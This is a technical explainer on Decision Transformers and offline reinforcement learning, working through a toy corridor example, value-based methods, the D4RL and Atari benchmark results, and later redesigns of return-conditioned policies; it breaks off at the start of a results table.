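# Decision Transformers and eliciting policies from pretrained sequence models

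## Policies, returns and learning from recorded behaviour

A Decision Transformer is a neural network that controls an agent, such as a robot or a game player, by predicting the next action in a record of behaviour. Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Decision Transformer* (2021). They trained the network on recorded episodes in which each step was labelled with the reward still to come. At run time they supplied a high label, and the network predicted the actions. Conventional reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions over time, instead adjusts one rule of behaviour during training to earn as much reward as possible. Researchers have since applied the Decision Transformer approach to large models for games, robots and language. In its most ambitious form, the idea is that asking a broadly trained model for good behaviour will replace training for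 reward.

### A robot in a corridor

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 4. The *state* is the cell where the robot stands. The robot has two *actions*, left and right. Every move earns a *reward* of −1, except the move into the dock, which earns +10 and ends the episode. If the robot moves left from cell 1, it hits the wall and stays in cell 1.

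A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; "go right with probability 0.8 in every cell" is one. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The sum of the rewards in the episode is its *return*, and the sum from the present step to the end is the *return-to-go*. Suppose the robot always starts in cell 2 and an engineer has kept three trajectories:

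| Episode | Moves | Rewards | Return | Return-to-go at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, right | −1, +10 | 9 | 9, 10 |
| B | left, right, right, right | −1, −1, −1, +10 | 7 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| C | left, left, left, left, then the engineer stops it | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4 | −4, −3, −2, −1 |

The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The sum is an expected value because chance may affect both the actions and their results. Many methods also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more the longer it is delayed. The corridor example needs no discount, so γ is 1 there.

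In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner gets a fixed set of trajectories and no new interaction, so the robot can't go back into the corridor and try things as it ordinarily would. Hospitals and road traffic are the usual examples of places where trial and error is too dangerous. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data is called the *behaviour policy*, and often nobody knows exactly what it was.

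### Three ways to get a policy from a record

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning in which the model learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, ignoring reward. The three episodes contain four moves from cell 2, two left and two right, so a clone goes left there half the time. A clone can be about as good or as bad as whoever produced the data.

A simple fix, called *filtered imitation*, is to discard the poor episodes before cloning. If only episode A is kept, the resulting robot always goes right. Chen and colleagues call this method %BC, where 10%BC means cloning the top 10% of recorded steps, ranked by the return of their episode. They concede that it is not a realistic offline method, because finding the best percentage requires running the resulting policies in the environment.

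*Value-based* methods use the reward at each step. They learn a *value function*, here an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The basic operation is the Bellman backup. For a recorded move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it sets

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Start with every estimate at 0. Episode A includes a move right from cell 3 into the dock. Nothing follows it, so Q(3, right) becomes 10. The same episode includes a move right from cell 2 to cell 3 with reward −1, and the backup gives

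Q(2, right) ← −1 + max{Q(3, left), Q(3, right)} = −1 + max{0, 10} = 9

Backups on episode B then give Q(1, right) = −1 + 9 = 8 and Q(2, left) = −1 + 8 = 7. In cell 2, moving right now has a value of 9 and moving left has a value of 7, so a policy that picks the higher-valued action moves right, toward the dock.

The estimate of 9 came partly from the estimate of 10 for the next cell. Training one value estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*. It carries information between episodes that pass through the same state. This makes *stitching* possible, which means combining parts of different trajectories into behaviour better than any single one of them.

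### Why value estimates go wrong on recorded data

The corridor has few enough states for a table of values. A real task has too many, so a neural network estimates the values with shared weights, and updating one value changes others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger with a two-state example. A single weight w gives the first state the value w and the second state 2w. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are 0, so the correct weight is w = 0.

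Let w be 1 and γ be 0.9. A backup on the first state compares its estimate, 1, with a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises w to 1.08. This also raises the second state's value to 2.16, so the next target rises to about 1.94. Every further update multiplies w by 1.08, and the estimate moves further from the true value. An agent following the real dynamics would visit the second state several times for each visit to the first, and updates there would bring w back down. Recorded data from some other policy (*off-policy* data) may contain too few of those visits. In their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning the "deadly triad".

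The deadly triad is less dangerous in practice than its name suggests. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 configurations of the deep Q-network (DQN), an Atari-playing agent that combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, on 57 games. No run diverged without limit, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning produced values above 100, the maximum possible true value in those games, and estimates frequently passed a million before coming back down. These agents kept playing while they learned, which gave them a source of correction that an offline learner lacks.

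The lack of correction matters most for actions that the data do not contain. None of the three episodes includes a move left from cell 3. The true value of that move is 8, because it wastes one step and then the return from cell 2 is 9. A network will still output a value for it. Suppose it outputs 14. The backup for moving right from cell 2 uses the maximum over the actions in cell 3, so it becomes −1 + 14 = 13, and the overestimate spreads back down the corridor. The resulting policy goes left in cell 3 and right in cell 2, so the robot moves between the two forever. If the network had output 3 instead, the maximum would have been the correct value of 10. Errors therefore do not average out, because taking the maximum favours overestimates.

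A robot free to experiment would try the left move, see what reward it earned and lower its estimate. A robot learning offline can't make that correction, and the search for high values keeps steering its policy towards actions whose values are overestimated, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, also describes worst cases in which bootstrapping errors grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task.

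Kumar and colleagues' remedy, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), adds a penalty to training that lowers the estimated values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. With a large enough penalty, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, so an action no longer gets a high estimate merely because it is missing from the data.

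### The two benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two collections of recordings. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released the first in *D4RL*. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which earn reward mainly by moving forward. Each body comes with several datasets, and three of them recur:

- *Medium*: one million steps from a policy whose training the researchers stopped early. Its score is about a third of an expert's.
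- *Medium-replay*: everything the learning agent experienced on its way to that medium level, between roughly 100,000 and 200,000 steps of very mixed quality.
- *Medium-expert*: two million steps, half from the medium policy and half from an expert.

Scores follow the formula 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score). A score of 0 matches the average return of uniformly random actions. For locomotion, a score of 100 matches the return of an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a strong value-based algorithm, and free access to the simulator.

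The medium datasets show how much that access helped. The first, second and fourth rows below come from Fu and colleagues. The third comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran their own cloning experiments because they thought the published scores were weak.

| Method, trained on medium data only | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no interaction | −4.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
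| Behaviour cloning, D4RL scores | 36.1 | 29.0 | 6.6 |
| Behaviour cloning, rerun | 43.1 | 63.9 | 77.3 |
| CQL | 44.4 | 58.0 | 79.2 |

The algorithm used to set the 100 mark does little better than random movement when it learns only from a fixed dataset. CQL makes up most of that shortfall, but it barely beats the rerun behaviour-cloning baselines overall and loses to them on Hopper. When a paper claims that a new offline method beats older ones, the first thing to check is how well the simple baselines were run.

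Filtering helps when the recorded episodes vary in quality. On Hopper's medium-replay data, cloning everything scored 27.6 and cloning the top tenth scored 70.6. On Hopper's medium data, where one policy produced every step and the episodes are similar in quality, the same filter raised the score only from 63.9 to 65.9.

The second collection consists of recorded Atari play. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained five DQN agents on each of 60 games and saved every transition, about 50 million per agent, from the start of training to the end. Value-based learning worked offline on this large, varied dataset without any conservative penalty, which means that overestimation is partly a problem of narrow data. The best method beat the fully trained DQN agent on 49 of the 60 games.

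Chen and colleagues used a much smaller subset, 1% of the data or 500,000 transitions, on four games. Filtering lowers scores at that size. On Breakout, cloning the whole subset scored 138.9 and cloning only the top tenth scored 28.5, though scores varied widely across the three training runs.

The Decision Transformer paper scores Atari games on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional human player is 100. In Breakout, random play earns 2 points and the professional earns 30, so the cloned policy's 40.9 points become 100 × (40.9 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 138.9. In Seaquest, the professional earns 42,055 points, and a clone that earned 969 scored 2.1. An average over the games therefore depends heavily on Breakout and very little on Seaquest. Agarwal and colleagues set 100 at the fully trained DQN agent instead, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

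D4RL was still the default offline benchmark in November 2026, according to *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library of reproducible datasets, even though D4RL's original software no longer has maintainers. The reference experts for Minari's new locomotion data are stronger than D4RL's, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d, so a score of 100 stands for a higher return than it does in D4RL. The new data also barely separate the methods on Hopper, where six algorithms, including cloning and CQL, average between 94.5 and 96.1.

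### Modelling sequences instead of values

The Decision Transformer uses the architecture of language models, the *autoregressive transformer*. This network takes in a sequence of tokens, small units such as fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, across a large body of sequences. Attention layers build each position's output as a weighted average of information from other positions, with more weight on those whose content better matches a query computed at that position. *Causal* attention limits that average to the current and earlier positions, so the token being predicted cannot influence its own prediction. The *context window* is the number of tokens the network can take in at once. To generate text, a user supplies an opening, the *prompt*, and a program then repeatedly samples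 a token from the predicted probabilities and appends it to the sequence. The prompt changes the probabilities of all later tokens without changing the network's weights. For example, a model trained on both recipes and contracts will continue with a recipe after "preheat the oven".

The same procedure works when the tokens are the robot's cells and moves instead of words, with the return-to-go written in at each step. A model that has learned the corridor record in this form retains the behaviour of all three episodes. In cell 2, it predicts a move right when given a return-to-go of 9, as in episode A, and a move left when given −4, as in episode C. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore choose among the policies it has modelled at run time. Value-based learning on the same record instead optimises a single policy during training, which is to go right, and keeps no usable copy of the alternatives.

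## How a Decision Transformer turns control into prediction

An ordinary record of an episode lists each reward after the action that earned it. When the agent chooses an action, the record contains only past rewards, which an operator can't use to request high future rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode, and placed it before the action. A program can compute this sum for every step of a finished recording, but at run time the operator has to supply it.

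### From a trajectory to tokens

A trajectory of T steps becomes the sequence

(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T)

where R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T is the return-to-go at step t, with no discount. Episode A from the corridor becomes (9, cell 2, right, 10, cell 3, right). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this order as a convention that some implementations vary. They all need causal attention, though, because otherwise the network could simply copy the recorded action, which sits one place further along.

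A transformer works on vectors, which in these experiments are 128 numbers long. A return is a single number, a simulated robot's state is a list of measurements, and an Atari state is a stack of images. The model therefore uses a separate learned linear map to convert each kind of input into a vector, except that Atari states go through a small image-processing network instead. It then adds a learned vector for the time step to each of these vectors. All three tokens of a step share the same time-step vector, whereas a language model normally gives each token its own position.

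The network receives the last K steps as 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for the locomotion tasks, 50 for Pong and 30 for the other Atari games. The networks are tiny compared with language models, with three layers for locomotion and six for Atari, but they are larger than usual for reinforcement learning on these tasks. The team found that the extra size helped because the network has to model a range of returns.

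Inside each layer, every token's vector produces a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position i is

zᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

where both sums run over positions up to i. A token from twenty steps ago can thus affect the current prediction within a single layer. A Bellman backup moves the effect of a reward back by only one step. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to help when an action pays off much later.

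### Training on actions alone

Training draws random windows of K steps from the recordings. At each state token the network outputs a prediction âₜ of the action, and the loss compares it with the recorded action aₜ. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared error

L = (1/K) Σ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖²

For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action. The loss does not cover predictions of states or returns. Chen and colleagues tried adding those predictions and saw no improvement, so the standard model omits them. It learns which action followed a given history and label, without explicitly learning how that action will affect the world.

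If the force on a joint is −1 in half of the matching records and +1 in the other half, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0, which appears in none of them. The model depends on the label and the history to tell such cases apart. The discrete version can give −1 and +1 a probability of one half each instead of averaging them.

The training targets are recorded actions, so they stay fixed throughout training. Training uses no bootstrapping, which removes one part of the deadly triad. "Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" conjectures that the method needs no penalty like the one in CQL because it never searches for actions with high estimated values.

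### The run-time loop

To run the model, an operator supplies a target return and the starting state. A program then repeatedly gets an action from the network, carries it out, subtracts the reward from the target, and appends the new target and state to the sequence. Once the sequence is longer than K steps, the program drops the oldest step.

Suppose a model has learned the corridor record perfectly, the robot stands in cell 2, and the operator asks for a return of 7.

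| Step | Return-to-go supplied | Cell | Predicted action | Reward | Next return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | left | −1 | 7 − (−1) = 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | right | −1 | 8 − (−1) = 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | right | −1 | 9 − (−1) = 10 |

At the fourth step the robot moves from cell 3 into the dock, earns 10, and the target falls to 0. The robot was in cell 2 at steps 1 and 3 but moved in opposite directions, because the target had changed from 7 to 9. To get the direct route, an operator would have started with a target of 9.

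The subtraction keeps the run-time labels consistent with the training labels, because R̂ₜ₊₁ = R̂ₜ − rₜ holds at every step of a recording. But it can also produce a label that no recorded step has. For example, if the robot's wheels slipped in cell 3 and it lost a point without moving, the target would rise to 11.

The operator has to choose the first target. For Hopper and Walker2d, Chen and colleagues used roughly an expert's return (3,600 and 5,000 points). For HalfCheetah they used about half of an expert's return, because the recorded returns were lower. For Atari they used either one or five times the highest return in the dataset. They tried several multiples first, which requires playing the games, so the choice of target was not purely offline. They raised the same objection to filtered imitation.

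### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduced the idea with a small problem with a known best answer. An agent moves between the 20 nodes of a random graph with one-way edges and tries to reach a goal node. It earns −1 per step until it gets there, so the return is the negative of the path length. The training data are 1,000 ten-step random walks and include no deliberate attempts to find a short path.

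In this example, the model also predicts the return-to-go tokens, which means that nobody has to know the best path length in advance. At each node, a program multiplies the model's probability for each remaining path length k by a preference for short paths:

P(k) ∝ P_model(k) × (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, with T = 10

Suppose the model gives a path of 5 steps a probability of 0.30 and a path of 2 steps a probability of 0.02. The preference term multiplies the odds of the shorter path relative to the longer one by (9/6)¹⁰, or about 58, which makes the shorter path almost four times as likely. A path of 1 step with a model probability of only 0.0001 stays unlikely, because the preference term multiplies its odds relative to the 5-step path by just 165. The program therefore targets the shortest path that is realistic under the model, and the model then predicts an action to match.

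The generated paths were close to the shortest possible length. Most could have been copied from part of a single recorded walk, but 15.8% combined pieces of different walks. For example, suppose one walk goes A, B, C, D, goal and another goes E, B, goal. From A, the only recorded route takes 4 steps and starts with a move to B. At B, the program chooses a path length again. The recorded lengths from there include 3 steps and 1 step, and the preference term favours 1 step by about 9 to 1. If the model's own predictions don't override that preference, the agent takes the path A, B, goal, which is in neither recorded walk.

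The main experiments leave out this second choice. They use no preference term, and the program only subtracts rewards from the first target. In the example, it would reach B with a label for 3 steps, which matches the long route through C and D. The shortest-path result is therefore evidence for a stronger algorithm than the one used in the benchmarks, and it comes from a small graph where each valid move always has the same outcome.

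### The results in 2021

The Atari comparison used the 1% subset of the DQN data and reported scores on the professional-player scale. The ± figures are the spread over three training runs.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

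Chen and colleagues fairly described the method as competitive with CQL on three of the four games. Its lead on Breakout is smaller than the spread between runs. On Qbert, the Decision Transformer earned about 2,200 points, slightly fewer than cloning without return labels, while CQL earned about 14,000. The four scores average 97.9 for the Decision Transformer and 107.2 for CQL.

The D4RL locomotion results looked stronger. Each of the first three rows below averages the scores for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

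| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 90.7 | 58.7 |
| Medium | 61.4 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| All nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 47.7 |

On the medium data, which came from one policy of fairly even quality, the return label made no difference to the average. The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL comes entirely from three of the nine datasets: HalfCheetah medium-expert, Hopper medium-replay and Walker2d medium-replay. CQL leads by one point on the other six combined.

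Those three CQL scores came from the original CQL paper, and they have not held up. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists CQL at 91.6, 95.0 and 77.2 on the same three tasks, up from 62.4, 48.6 and 26.7 in the 2021 comparison. There, CQL averages 80.6 over the nine datasets and the Decision Transformer averages 76.2, so the 2021 ranking is a poor guide to which method is better.

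The averages are also sometimes misreported. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares the Decision Transformer's 74.7 with 54.2 for CQL, but the CQL figure includes three further datasets for Reacher, a simulated arm, on which CQL did badly. With Reacher included, the Decision Transformer averages 69.2. Cloning's two averages appear the wrong way round in the 2021 paper itself, which gives 46.4 without Reacher, although the nine scores average 47.7.

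A clearer difference appeared when Chen and colleagues gave all of each episode's reward as one sum at the last step.

| Hopper data | Decision Transformer, normal reward | Decision Transformer, delayed | CQL, normal reward | CQL, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 |
| Medium-replay | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 |

The change barely affects the Decision Transformer's training data. In the corridor, episode A's rewards of −1 and +10 would become 0 and 9, and its labels would change from 9, 10 to 9, 9. Every step's label would then be the episode's total return. CQL has to pass the final reward back through the whole episode by bootstrapping, and it failed to. Filtered imitation, which also ranks episodes by their total return, scored 102.6 on the delayed medium-expert data, so the robustness does not depend on the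 transformer.

### Why a longer context helped

In principle, a player needs only the current state in these Atari games, because each state already combines several recent frames. But the Decision Transformer did much worse with a context of one step. Its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout, from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, and from 2.5 to 0.6 on Seaquest. It changed little on Qbert, where the method was already weak.

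Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the context helps the network identify which policy produced the actions. The Atari recordings follow a DQN agent through its training, so the same screen may appear in both clumsy and skilled play. Thirty steps may make it obvious which policy is playing, though a single step gives few clues. This hypothesis fits the idea of a model that holds many policies, but the team did not test it directly. On the locomotion tasks, contexts of 5, 20 and 100 steps gave similar results, so the benefit of a longer context depends on the data or the task.

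### Earlier methods that condition on outcomes

The Decision Transformer's label and its subtraction loop both existed before 2021. The underlying idea, hindsight, is that an agent's record correctly demonstrates how to get the result it got, whatever the agent was trying to do. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) can store an episode in which a robot misses its goal a second time, with a goal the robot did reach. An ordinary value-based algorithm such as DQN then learns from the relabelled episodes, so the method changes the data but still uses bootstrapping.

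Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, removed the value function. Their network takes a state and a command, "obtain this much reward in this many steps", and predicts an action. With few enough states, counting would do the same job:

B(a | s, return, horizon) = (matching segments that begin with a) / (all matching segments)

A segment is any stretch of a recorded episode, and it matches if it starts in state s and has the requested length and total reward. In the corridor record, two segments start in cell 2 and have a total reward of 9 over two steps. Both begin with a move right, so that move gets a probability of 1. Four segments start in cell 2 and have a reward of −1 over one step. Two of them begin with a move right, so for this command the move gets a probability of one half. A real task has too many possible commands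 to count matches for each one, so a network estimates the missing probabilities.

After each step, their agent subtracts the reward from the requested return and one from the requested number of steps. In the game LunarLander, subtracting negative rewards raised the requested return above anything the agent could achieve, as in the slipping-wheels example, so Srivastava and colleagues capped it at an estimate of the maximum return. The main difference from the Decision Transformer is that the upside-down agent collects its own data, starting with random actions. It keeps only its best episodes, trains on them, and then sets its next requested returns between their average and one standard deviation above it. Because it discards the poor episodes, the finished agent may no longer produce low returns when they are requested.

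In the same month, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, published a closely related method and derived it from an optimisation problem. The aim is to maximise expected return while keeping the distribution of trajectories close to the data. Closeness here means a limit on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a trajectory τ with return Z, the solution is

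p*(τ, Z) ∝ p(τ, Z) × exp(Z/β)

where a smaller β allows a larger move away from the data. The solution splits into two parts. The distribution of trajectories given a return, p(τ | Z), stays exactly as it was in the data, and a model can learn it by imitation. The distribution of returns shifts towards high values. With β = 2, the corridor's three returns of 9, 7 and −4, which were equally common in the record, get probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.1%. In this derivation, all the improvement comes from asking for better returns, and none comes from changing what the model predicts for a given return.

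Kumar, Peng and Levine used a policy that looked at one state at a time. They found that the network could ignore the target return if it was just another input, and that multiplying the network's internal signals by a function of the target gave substantially better results. They also tried replacing the return with the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the estimated value of its state. This worked better, but it requires a value function. They still reported a "significant gap" to the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

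Chen and colleagues consider that policy the most similar to a Decision Transformer with K = 1. They added the long context and the fixed dataset, and presented the problem as sequence modelling, where larger models and more data had already improved results on language.

### The Trajectory Transformer

Janner and colleagues framed the problem similarly at about the same time. Their Trajectory Transformer, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021), also treats episodes as sequences, but it converts states, actions and rewards into discrete tokens and learns to predict all of them. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists predicting all three as one of two differences from the Decision Transformer, which is trained to predict only actions.

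The second is how the model chooses an action. The Trajectory Transformer plans by beam search, a method from machine translation that extends several candidate sequences at once and repeatedly drops the worst. It ranks the candidates by predicted reward instead of by probability, which translation programs use. In the corridor, it could generate "left, then cell 1, then −1" and "right, then cell 3, then −1", continue both, and find that the second reaches the dock sooner.

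The Trajectory Transformer therefore contains a model of the world, and the designer decides how much it searches. Searching requires generating many tokens before each move. A Decision Transformer instead produces its action in one pass and relies on the label to elicit good behaviour.

### Redesigns in 2026

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that, of the returns-to-go in the model's input, only the latest should matter. In the run-time table, for example, the labels are 7, 8 and 9. Once the model has the 9, the 7 and 8 add only the fact that the last two rewards were both −1. Under the standard assumptions of reinforcement learning, past states and actions already contain everything the agent can know about its situation, so past rewards add nothing.

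Their Decoupled DT gives the transformer only states and actions. The latest return-to-go comes in at the end, where it rescales the output vector x:

output = γ(R̂) × (x − mean of x) / (spread of x) + β(R̂)

The functions γ and β are a single learned linear layer. The sequence shrinks from 3K tokens to 2K, and because the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, it falls to 4/9 of what it was.

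The average score over the nine locomotion datasets also rose, from 75.0 in the team's own run of the original design to 82.6. Nearly half of that gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium, which went from 68.3 to 99.4. The team attribute the improvement to removing redundant labels, but when they kept the original architecture and only hid the old labels from it, no score changed by more than 1.5 points. The gain seems to come mostly from how the label enters the network, which recalls Kumar, Peng and Levine's finding about multiplication. On the puzzle game 2048, the two designs scored the same.

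The group's next design, SlimDT, puts the return information into the state vectors before the transformer processes them. Wang and colleagues tested it on tasks in which a simulated hand has to turn a pen, hammer a nail or open a door. The history of returns did matter in these tasks. Rescaling by one return at a time failed, but a version that combined the whole series of returns with the whole series of states worked. They argue that a tiny change in the hand's position can cause a large jump in reward, so past rewards contain information that is hard for the network to extract from the states. The claim that only the latest return matters therefore holds when the states make the situation clear.

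SlimDT's reported average on the hand tasks is 53.1, compared with 32.2 for the original Decision Transformer. The 53.1 figure uses the best of eight variants, chosen separately for each task. The best single variant averages 48.3, which is still a large improvement.

*Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) addresses the limit of K steps by adding layers that keep adjusting some of their own weights during an episode, so they can retain information after it has left the context window. In a memory test where the agent must repeat a list of instructions after a delay, the model could use information from 20 times further back than its window. It did so reliably only when the observations labelled each instruction's place in the list. When they gave only a signal to start repeating, it scored about −5.7, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives −9. The training episodes all came from a perfect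 policy, so the test measures memory, not how well the return label selects behaviour.

The evidence on that last point has shifted since 2021. Chen and colleagues varied the target return and found that the achieved return followed it closely, with an almost perfect match on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, ran the original model and several successors at targets spaced 100 points apart, with 30 episodes for each. They found large gaps between the target and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, changing the target had almost no effect.

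Their remedy adds a value function Q to the training. The program shifts the labels by a random amount δ and compares the action predicted before the shift, a, with the one predicted after it, a′. Training penalises the network whenever

sign(δ) × (Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)) < 0

which means that a higher request led to a worse action, or a lower request to a better one. This improved control over the return across the D4RL tasks. It also brings back bootstrapping, which Chen and colleagues had set out to avoid, although the penalty checks only which of two actions has the higher value, so an error that inflates both estimates equally does no harm.

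## What asking for a return selects from the data

A model that predicts actions from a state and a return label is estimating a conditional probability, and Bayes' rule shows what goes into it. With unlimited data and perfect learning, the policy that results from asking for a return g in state s is

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The first factor, P(a | s), is the behaviour policy. P(g | s, a) is how often the return g followed action a in state s, and P(g | s) is how often it followed the state overall. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this formula in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They interpret it as a reweighting of the behaviour policy, in which conditioning on g makes an action more likely if g followed that action more often than it followed the state overall. Training a language model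 on reward with a KL penalty also produces a reweighted distribution, though with different weights.

### Counting one state

Suppose 100 recorded episodes pass through the same junction, where the agent can go left or right.

| Action | Return 0 | Return 5 | Return 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40 | 36 | 4 | 80 |
| Right | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |

The behaviour policy goes left 80% of the time. A return of 10 followed 5% of the left moves, 30% of the right moves and 10% of all moves, so a request for 10 gives

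P(left | 10) = 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.4

P(right | 10) = 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.6

The label has tripled the probability of going right and halved the probability of going left. Asking for a return of 0 would instead raise the probability of going left to 91%.

The model still goes left 40% of the time, although left moves earned 2.75 on average and right moves earned 5.5. A value-based method that learned those averages would always go right. The left moves do no harm if later actions explain why the same move led to different returns, because the label also selects those actions and the model copies the four episodes that went left and still earned 10. If luck explains the difference, requesting a high return can't reproduce it, and going left lowers the model's average return.

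The formula assigns zero probability to any action that never occurs in the record, whatever the weight. For a return that never occurs, the formula becomes 0/0 and is undefined. In both cases, a real network's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

The outcome can be several returns instead of a single total. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula this way, so an operator can ask for a combination of returns.

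### Is this just filtered imitation?

At the junction, an engineer could keep only the ten episodes that earned 10 and clone them. Four went left and six went right, so the clone would go left 40% of the time, as often as the model with the label does. A filter is also a condition, but it selects returns above a threshold rather than one particular return. If the engineer also kept the episodes that earned 5, the clone would go left 71% of the time.

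With unlimited data, the main advantage of the label is that an operator can change it later. With limited data, labeling also keeps episodes that a filter would discard. In the corridor example, keeping only episode A leaves no moves from cell 1. Episode B earned less because of its first move, but its other three moves were the best available, as their labels of 8, 9 and 10 show. A Decision Transformer can learn from those moves.

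Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the same point formally. If a filter keeps a tenth of the episodes, its guarantee depends on a tenth of the sample size. They expect return labels to work better than filtering when poor episodes still contain useful information about the environment. But the labelled model has to learn a policy for every return, which may require a larger network and cancel some of the benefit.

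Chen and colleagues ran the comparison in the original paper. On eight medium and medium-replay datasets, including the Reacher arm, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7. They give the Decision Transformer's average as 56.1, though the eight scores they list average 54.9. The filter was ahead on five of the eight. On Atari the result was very different:

| Game | Decision Transformer | Top 10% cloned | Top 25% | Top 40% | Everything cloned |
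|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer scored far higher on Breakout and Pong than behavior cloning on the most strictly filtered data. Its lead over cloning all the data is less certain, because the spreads across three training runs overlap on both games.

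Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data. The top tenth of the Atari subset has only 50,000 steps, and a network that learns from images needs many examples. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because filtering works well on the medium-replay locomotion datasets, which have at most about 400,000 steps and therefore even smaller top tenths. Locomotion states are short lists of measurements, which are much easier to learn from than images. The Atari clones also used the Decision Transformer's training settings, including a maximum of five passes over the data. If that limit applied to the filtered subsets too, the clone trained on the top tenth got about a tenth as many updates as the clone trained on all the data.

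The Decision Transformer had looked strongest against value-based learning when all the reward arrives at the end of an episode. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) tested this case by moving each episode's reward to its last step in the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. Cloning the top 10% of episodes by return with a small feedforward network averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. The cloned network had half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time. The cut-off was 10% for every dataset, which partly answers the objection that a filter needs tuning in the environment.

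Omori and colleagues argue that when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, a return label does little more than mark which episodes are good, something a filter already does. But when they trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered data alone, its average score fell from 75.4 to 72.9. This suggests that the model learns something from poor episodes, although the scores vary too much between runs to be sure.

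### Whether the transformer matters

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, removed the transformer and kept the label. RvS stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. Their network has two hidden layers and takes in only the current state and the average reward wanted per step. It has no attention and no memory of earlier steps. They compared it with other methods on twelve locomotion datasets, including three that contain only random actions:

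| Method | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
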